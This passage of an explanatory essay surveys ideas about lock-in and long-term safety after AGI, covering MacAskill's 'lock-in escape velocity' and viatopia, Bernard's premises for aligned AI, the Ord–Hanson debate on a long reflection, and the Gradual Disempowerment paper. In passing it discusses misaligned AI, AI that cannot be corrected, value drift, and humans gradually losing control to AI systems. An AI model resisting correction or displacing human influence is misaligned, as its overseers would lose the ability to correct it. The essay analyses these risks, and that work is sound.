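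A world government could hold power for a million years without planning that far ahead at the start. MacAskill imagines one that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, it has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting through the first 17 stages, which add up to 1.3 million years. If it instead had a 10 per cent chance of losing power every 10 years, it would almost certainly fall within 500 years. To have a chance of lasting for ever, it would also need the risk in each stage to keep falling, for the same mathematical reason that a civilisation needs its risk to keep falling.

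Finnveden and his co-authors say a feature of society is locked in at some moment if there was real doubt before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less doubt afterwards. People may still be able to change a locked-in feature. As MacAskill points out, rulers who could give up power but never will can shape the future as firmly as rulers who cannot give it up.

### What could still break it

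The 1 in 2,000 figure assumes that the copies fail independently. Malicious software that spread to every site would damage all the copies at once. If an event like that had a one in a million chance of happening each year, the institution would have a 63 per cent chance of suffering one within a million years, however many copies it kept.

Error correction also preserves any mistakes in the original. If the developers had described the constitution badly, every copy would contain the same error, and the system would resist attempts to correct it.

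Restarting the original AGI is a weaker check than it sounds. After a thousand years, it would have to learn about the current world largely from the AGIs it was checking, which could mislead it. It might also have to apply the constitution to cases the founders never imagined, such as whether a million copies of one person get a million votes. Two faithful copies of the original could disagree about such cases if they had learned about the new world in different orders.

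MacAskill lists other things that have brought down regimes, including new technology, natural disasters, leaders' mistakes, rebellions and foreign rivals. He expects most of these to become less of a threat. AI would improve forecasting, and once people had invented nearly everything, no new technology could upset the existing order. But this reassurance applies mainly to the distant future. In the first decades after AGI, inventions would probably arrive faster than ever, and the system for enforcing the constitution would be new and untested.

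Foreign rivals matter less if one government controls the world, or if defence is much easier than attack. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way to overcome them. MacAskill thinks star systems will probably be easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to cross several light years in view of the defenders, who could surround themselves with dust that would destroy any ship travelling near light speed.

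A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's argument, doubted that the future would settle down, because several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until one destroyed another. Natural selection would then go on shaping the future, much as it has shaped life on Earth. This is a good objection if attack remains easy and nobody dominates, but risk would remain high in such a world.

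### What AI would have to do to end the danger

An institution can last a very long time without making anyone safe. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard listed the premises people seem to rely on when they expect aligned AI to end the time of perils. Five of them concern what the AI has to achieve.

The AI has to be able to deal with all the other existential risks. Bernard suggests that even a very advanced AI may be unable to prevent supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. That isn't a serious problem if natural risks are as low as Ord thinks. Wars between great powers are more worrying, because AI could speed up the arms races that lead to them. Developers may also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it safe, which could leave it too weak to deal with these risks.

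The AI must also block any misaligned AI that somebody builds later. Nobody knows how much more capable than those systems it would have to be, or what freedoms people would have to give up so that it could watch for such systems.

The next two conditions have to hold indefinitely. The AI must stay aligned through every update and every attempt to tamper with it, and no bad actor may ever control it. Bernard's bad actors include terrorists and people who would use the AI to take a bigger share of the world's wealth. He even considers well-meaning people who don't want to settle space, because the argument he is examining depends on humanity having an enormous future.

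The last condition is that no unknown danger destroys humanity before anyone can deal with it. Bernard wrote in a comment that this seemed the least plausible of the five. The condition may be less demanding than it looks, since Ord thinks people can stay safe without foreseeing every risk if they reliably take new ones seriously from the start. But that wouldn't help with a technology that causes a catastrophe the first time anyone uses it.

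### The 18 premises

Bernard's full list has 18 premises. In a footnote, he assumed that all 18 are necessary and that they are independent of one another. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.00038 per cent (0.5^18). At 75 per cent each, it is 0.56 per cent.

He offered these numbers only as an illustration, and warned that the calculation is open to the "multiple stage fallacy". People commit this fallacy when they break a claim into many steps and multiply the probabilities without taking enough account of how the steps are connected, which can make almost any claim look very unlikely.

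The result would be especially misleading as an estimate of whether AI can make the world safe, because Bernard was examining the much bigger claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else people could do. His premises therefore include that the lives of animals won't be too bad, and that the value of the future is the sum of the value of the lives in it. The world could be perfectly safe even if both were false. Another premise is that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. If that is false, his argument loses a premise, but humanity is in less danger.

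If the five premises about what AI has to achieve are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 3.1 per cent, about 8,000 times higher than the figure for all 18. Even these five may not be necessary, because other things, such as the protective technologies on Shulman's list, might help to keep people safe.

The five premises also aren't independent. As Bernard notes, an AI that can deal with engineered pandemics and war is more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI as well. Suppose alignment and governance are equally likely to go well or badly, and that each premise is 90 per cent likely if they go well and 10 per cent likely if they go badly. Each premise still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if they were independent.

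But even if the five are correlated, the chance that all of them hold can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. Someone who thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that there are no fatal unknown dangers can't put the chance of all five above 5 per cent.

The conditions are also somewhat in tension. If nobody can tamper with an AI, bad actors can't capture it, but good people can't correct it either. Bernard describes value drift as a growing gap between the AI's goals and those of humanity at the time. By that standard, an AI that kept the same goals forever would drift out of alignment if people's values improved.

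### When the safeguards protect the wrong thing

MacAskill's other mechanisms could also help a bad regime last. Digital minds don't age, so if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose desires their makers can choose, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's desires too. A later dictator might not need a secret police, because a population designed to love its leader won't rebel.

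A moral mistake could last in the same way without any dictator. Societies have improved their values partly because the young don't fully share the beliefs of the old. If each generation could design the next to agree with it, this improvement might stop. People might also alter their own minds so that nothing could change their religion or politics, perhaps under pressure from neighbours who had already done it. If everyone did this, a democracy could keep holding free elections forever without its voters correcting any of their mistakes.

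This kind of lock-in might begin with a sensible safety measure. MacAskill expects very rapid AI progress to create threats such as widely available biological weapons, and governments would have good reasons to respond with more surveillance. That surveillance would also help them stay in power, and they might be very hard to remove by the time the emergency ended.

MacAskill therefore proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. His argument assumes that each generation eventually dies. Intelsat, an international project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and countries started to negotiate permanent ones five years later.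 Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

Expiry dates are risky for safeguards. If a ban on some lethal technology needs renewing every 20 years, and there is a 2 per cent chance that governments fail to agree each time, the ban has a 64 per cent chance of lapsing at least once in a thousand years. MacAskill also warns that people might spend huge resources competing for influence before each renewal. He thinks temporary commitments are most attractive where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AIs should have and who should own resources in space. This seems right, because a ban on engineered pandemics doesn't become less wise as people learn more, so it could last much longer than a law dividing up resources in space.

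### What the stable period is for

MIRI didn't describe how people would live during the stable period it wanted. Ord and MacAskill gave more detail in their idea of the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, according to which this could take tens of thousands of years. Ord suggested centuries or more in his book, and MacAskill once suggested a million years.

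Ord explained his version of the long reflection further in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He would ideally give it thousands of years, and calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable part of its future. He intended it to happen before anyone builds superintelligence, since nobody has to take that risk early. In the meantime, people could use narrower tools like Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. He wouldn't set up a formal body to run the reflection. He wants it to continue the messy process through which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved people's morals over the past three thousand years.

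MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, viatopia, of which the long reflection is one possible form. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage in which society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. MacAskill contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Most past utopias look terrible to later generations, and someone who only solves urgent problems has no good way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to be safer.

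Some of MacAskill's conditions are things a society would want whatever its goals were. These are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. The others help it to find out what its goals should be:

- It keeps a wide variety of futures possible.
- Its people are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
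- It organises public debate so that better arguments win over time.
- Its ways of making decisions help people to achieve what they value.
- It is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls this list provisional. The last item could conflict with the first, because arrangements that nobody can easily overturn also rule out some futures. For example, a constitution that permanently protects free debate is a form of lock-in, though probably one of the better ones.

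Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests how to get there without asking anyone to agree to a thousand years of thinking. When AI progress becomes very fast, the leading country could pause for a month, which might be short enough for it to keep its lead. Its leaders might then see that they need another month, and later several more. Similarly, representatives of every country could meet for a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, then adopt a temporary one for a year while they keep negotiating. At each step, people would know more and have better AI advisers than they do now.

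This proposal uses lock-in escape velocity for a good purpose, and its resemblance to harmful lock-in is a problem. A government that keeps extending its own emergency powers, always for good reasons and with the advice of its own AI, may sincerely believe that it is giving humanity time to reflect. The proposal would be safer if someone other than the people in charge had to approve each extension.

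### Would a long reflection ever end?

Robin Hanson thinks the idea is a mistake. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argued that irreversible change is normal. Small local choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that would be enormously expensive to undo. Cars reshaped the world's cities in this way, though nobody decided that they should. Preventing this sort of change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks such coordination would amount to a world government.

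He also expects people to get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to move on, and the reflection might never stop.

Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man. He says that he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until people could show that the risk was low or unavoidable. They don't want to ban all new technology until philosophers have finished. Hanson himself accepted that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible, so he and Ord disagree less on this point than the title of Hanson's post suggests. They still disagree about whether change could be slowed for centuries. Ord's reply doesn't settle who would decide that a step is radical, or how to stop a small group from vetoing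 it for ever.

In the comments on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader pointed out that societies changed very slowly for most of history, so people may be better suited to a static world than Hanson thinks. The same reader accepted that an endless reflection was a real danger, but preferred it to extinction or to a future with almost nothing people value now. Another commenter, apparently Hanson, disagreed about values as well as predictions. This commenter preferred an unrestricted "Age of Em", Hanson's forecast of an economy run by copies of human minds, to an eternal long reflection, and doubted that the rules people would choose after reflecting would improve on it.

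Another reader thought a long reflection would be too slow, because humanity will probably have built AGI within a century or two. Ord's version therefore depends on something like the international halt that MIRI wants, but a much longer one. Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that making the world safe enough to reflect may itself require a momentous political change, such as creating a global government, which people would have to choose before they had reflected.

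Thinking alone may also not be enough. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that limits on physical progress would make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. A commenter on Dai's essay gives the example of a student who trains for ten years to become a doctor and finds out in the first month of work that they hate it. If people learn what they value partly by trying things, a stable world has to let them try new ways of living on a small scale. Ord could accept this, since he objects only to irreversible steps.

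Dai worries instead that the people doing the reflecting aren't capable of doing it well. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, are easy to manipulate and care a great deal about status. Ord proposed reaching existential security before the long reflection, but Dai doubts that this order is possible. Until people have corrected most of these flaws, they might follow a persuasive but mistaken philosophy into a trap, or stop reflecting early because they felt sure they had the answer. Ord is sympathetic, but expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and escape them. He would still deal with the current dangers first.

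Ord's main evidence is the moral progress of the past three thousand years. During that time, no group could permanently force its mistakes on the whole world, and societies that went wrong had neighbours who did things differently. AGI could remove both protections. Dai and Ord both hold that nobody should gain the power to cut the process short, and this may be the most important requirement.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

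Ord would delay radical steps, but people could also lose control through ordinary ones. Jan Kulveit, who earlier criticised the idea of a pivotal act, and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

The paper's argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Elections and laws matter too, but they are easier to defend when those in power need the public. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, this dependence weakens. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. Culture could change in the same way if AIs produced most of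 what people read and watched, and kept many people company.

Each change would make the others harder to resist. Companies that had automated their work could spend their profits on lobbying for fewer restrictions, and AI-written media could persuade voters that this was good. A company that kept its human staff out of principle would lose business to one that didn't. This could happen without anyone wanting the outcome, which makes it a more serious version of Hanson's point about small choices.

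MacAskill expects much of this to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that as people come to trust AI systems, they will hand them more of their decisions, and that a few companies currently decide how those systems use their discretion. In *Better Futures* he warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. A general strike would have little effect if AI did 99 per cent of the work.

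This is a hard case because a world could meet all five of Bernard's conditions for AI and still end up here. AI could have eliminated pandemics and war, and every system could faithfully do what its operator asked. By Bostrom's threshold nothing has gone wrong, since nobody has died and GDP may be higher than ever. Ord would call it an existential catastrophe if people had permanently lost the ability to choose a better future, but nobody could identify the day they lost it. Each step might have been easy to reverse at the time.

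One objection is that people would notice they were losing influence, because excellent AI advisers could warn them, and that many would own shares in the companies that had replaced them. But the advice would help less than it might seem to, because the same advisers would tell company owners that they had to automate or go bankrupt. Shares would help only as long as the government protected property, and it would have less reason to do so once it no longer needed the owners. Still, nobody has shown that people would lose all their influence. Voters could insist on human judges and politicians even if AI were better at the job, as long as they acted while they still had some leverage.

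People can hand over decisions without losing control. Passengers let a pilot fly the plane but still choose where to go. People lose control when they can no longer take the decisions back. A country might keep the legal right to dismiss its AI administrators long after everyone had forgotten how to run a hospital or a power grid without them. People in a stable world would therefore have to track how much influence they really had, as well as how likely they were to die. Kulveit and his co-authors recommend developing ways to measure human influence. MacAskill suggests giving all citizens access to very capable AI advisers and making sure that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier.

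### What each author asks of a stable world

| | What has to hold | What has to stay open | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | Existential risk from all sources is low | The choice of humanity's long-run future | Security has no end date; the reflection ideally takes thousands of years |
| Bostrom | Policing and governance stop a vulnerability from devastating civilisation | Nothing, by his definition | As long as the vulnerability exists |
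| MIRI | Nobody can cause a catastrophe with AGI | Decisions about the long-run future | Until people reach robustly good conclusions |
| Bernard, for Rethink Priorities | AI handles all other risks, blocks misaligned AI, stays aligned and never falls into bad hands, and no unknown danger strikes first | Nothing in the five conditions, though he asks what freedoms people would lose | Indefinitely |
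| MacAskill | Catastrophic risk is very low, and nobody can easily overturn the arrangements for reflection | A wide variety of futures and moral views | Until society can steer itself to a near-best future |
| Dai | Nobody can permanently derail moral progress | The slow correction of human flaws | Until people can justify reshaping the universe |
| Hanson | At most, limits on change in a few important areas | Ordinary social and technological change | A limited time |
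| Kulveit and co-authors | People keep real influence over the economy, culture and government | The ability to take decisions back from AI | As long as AI can replace people |
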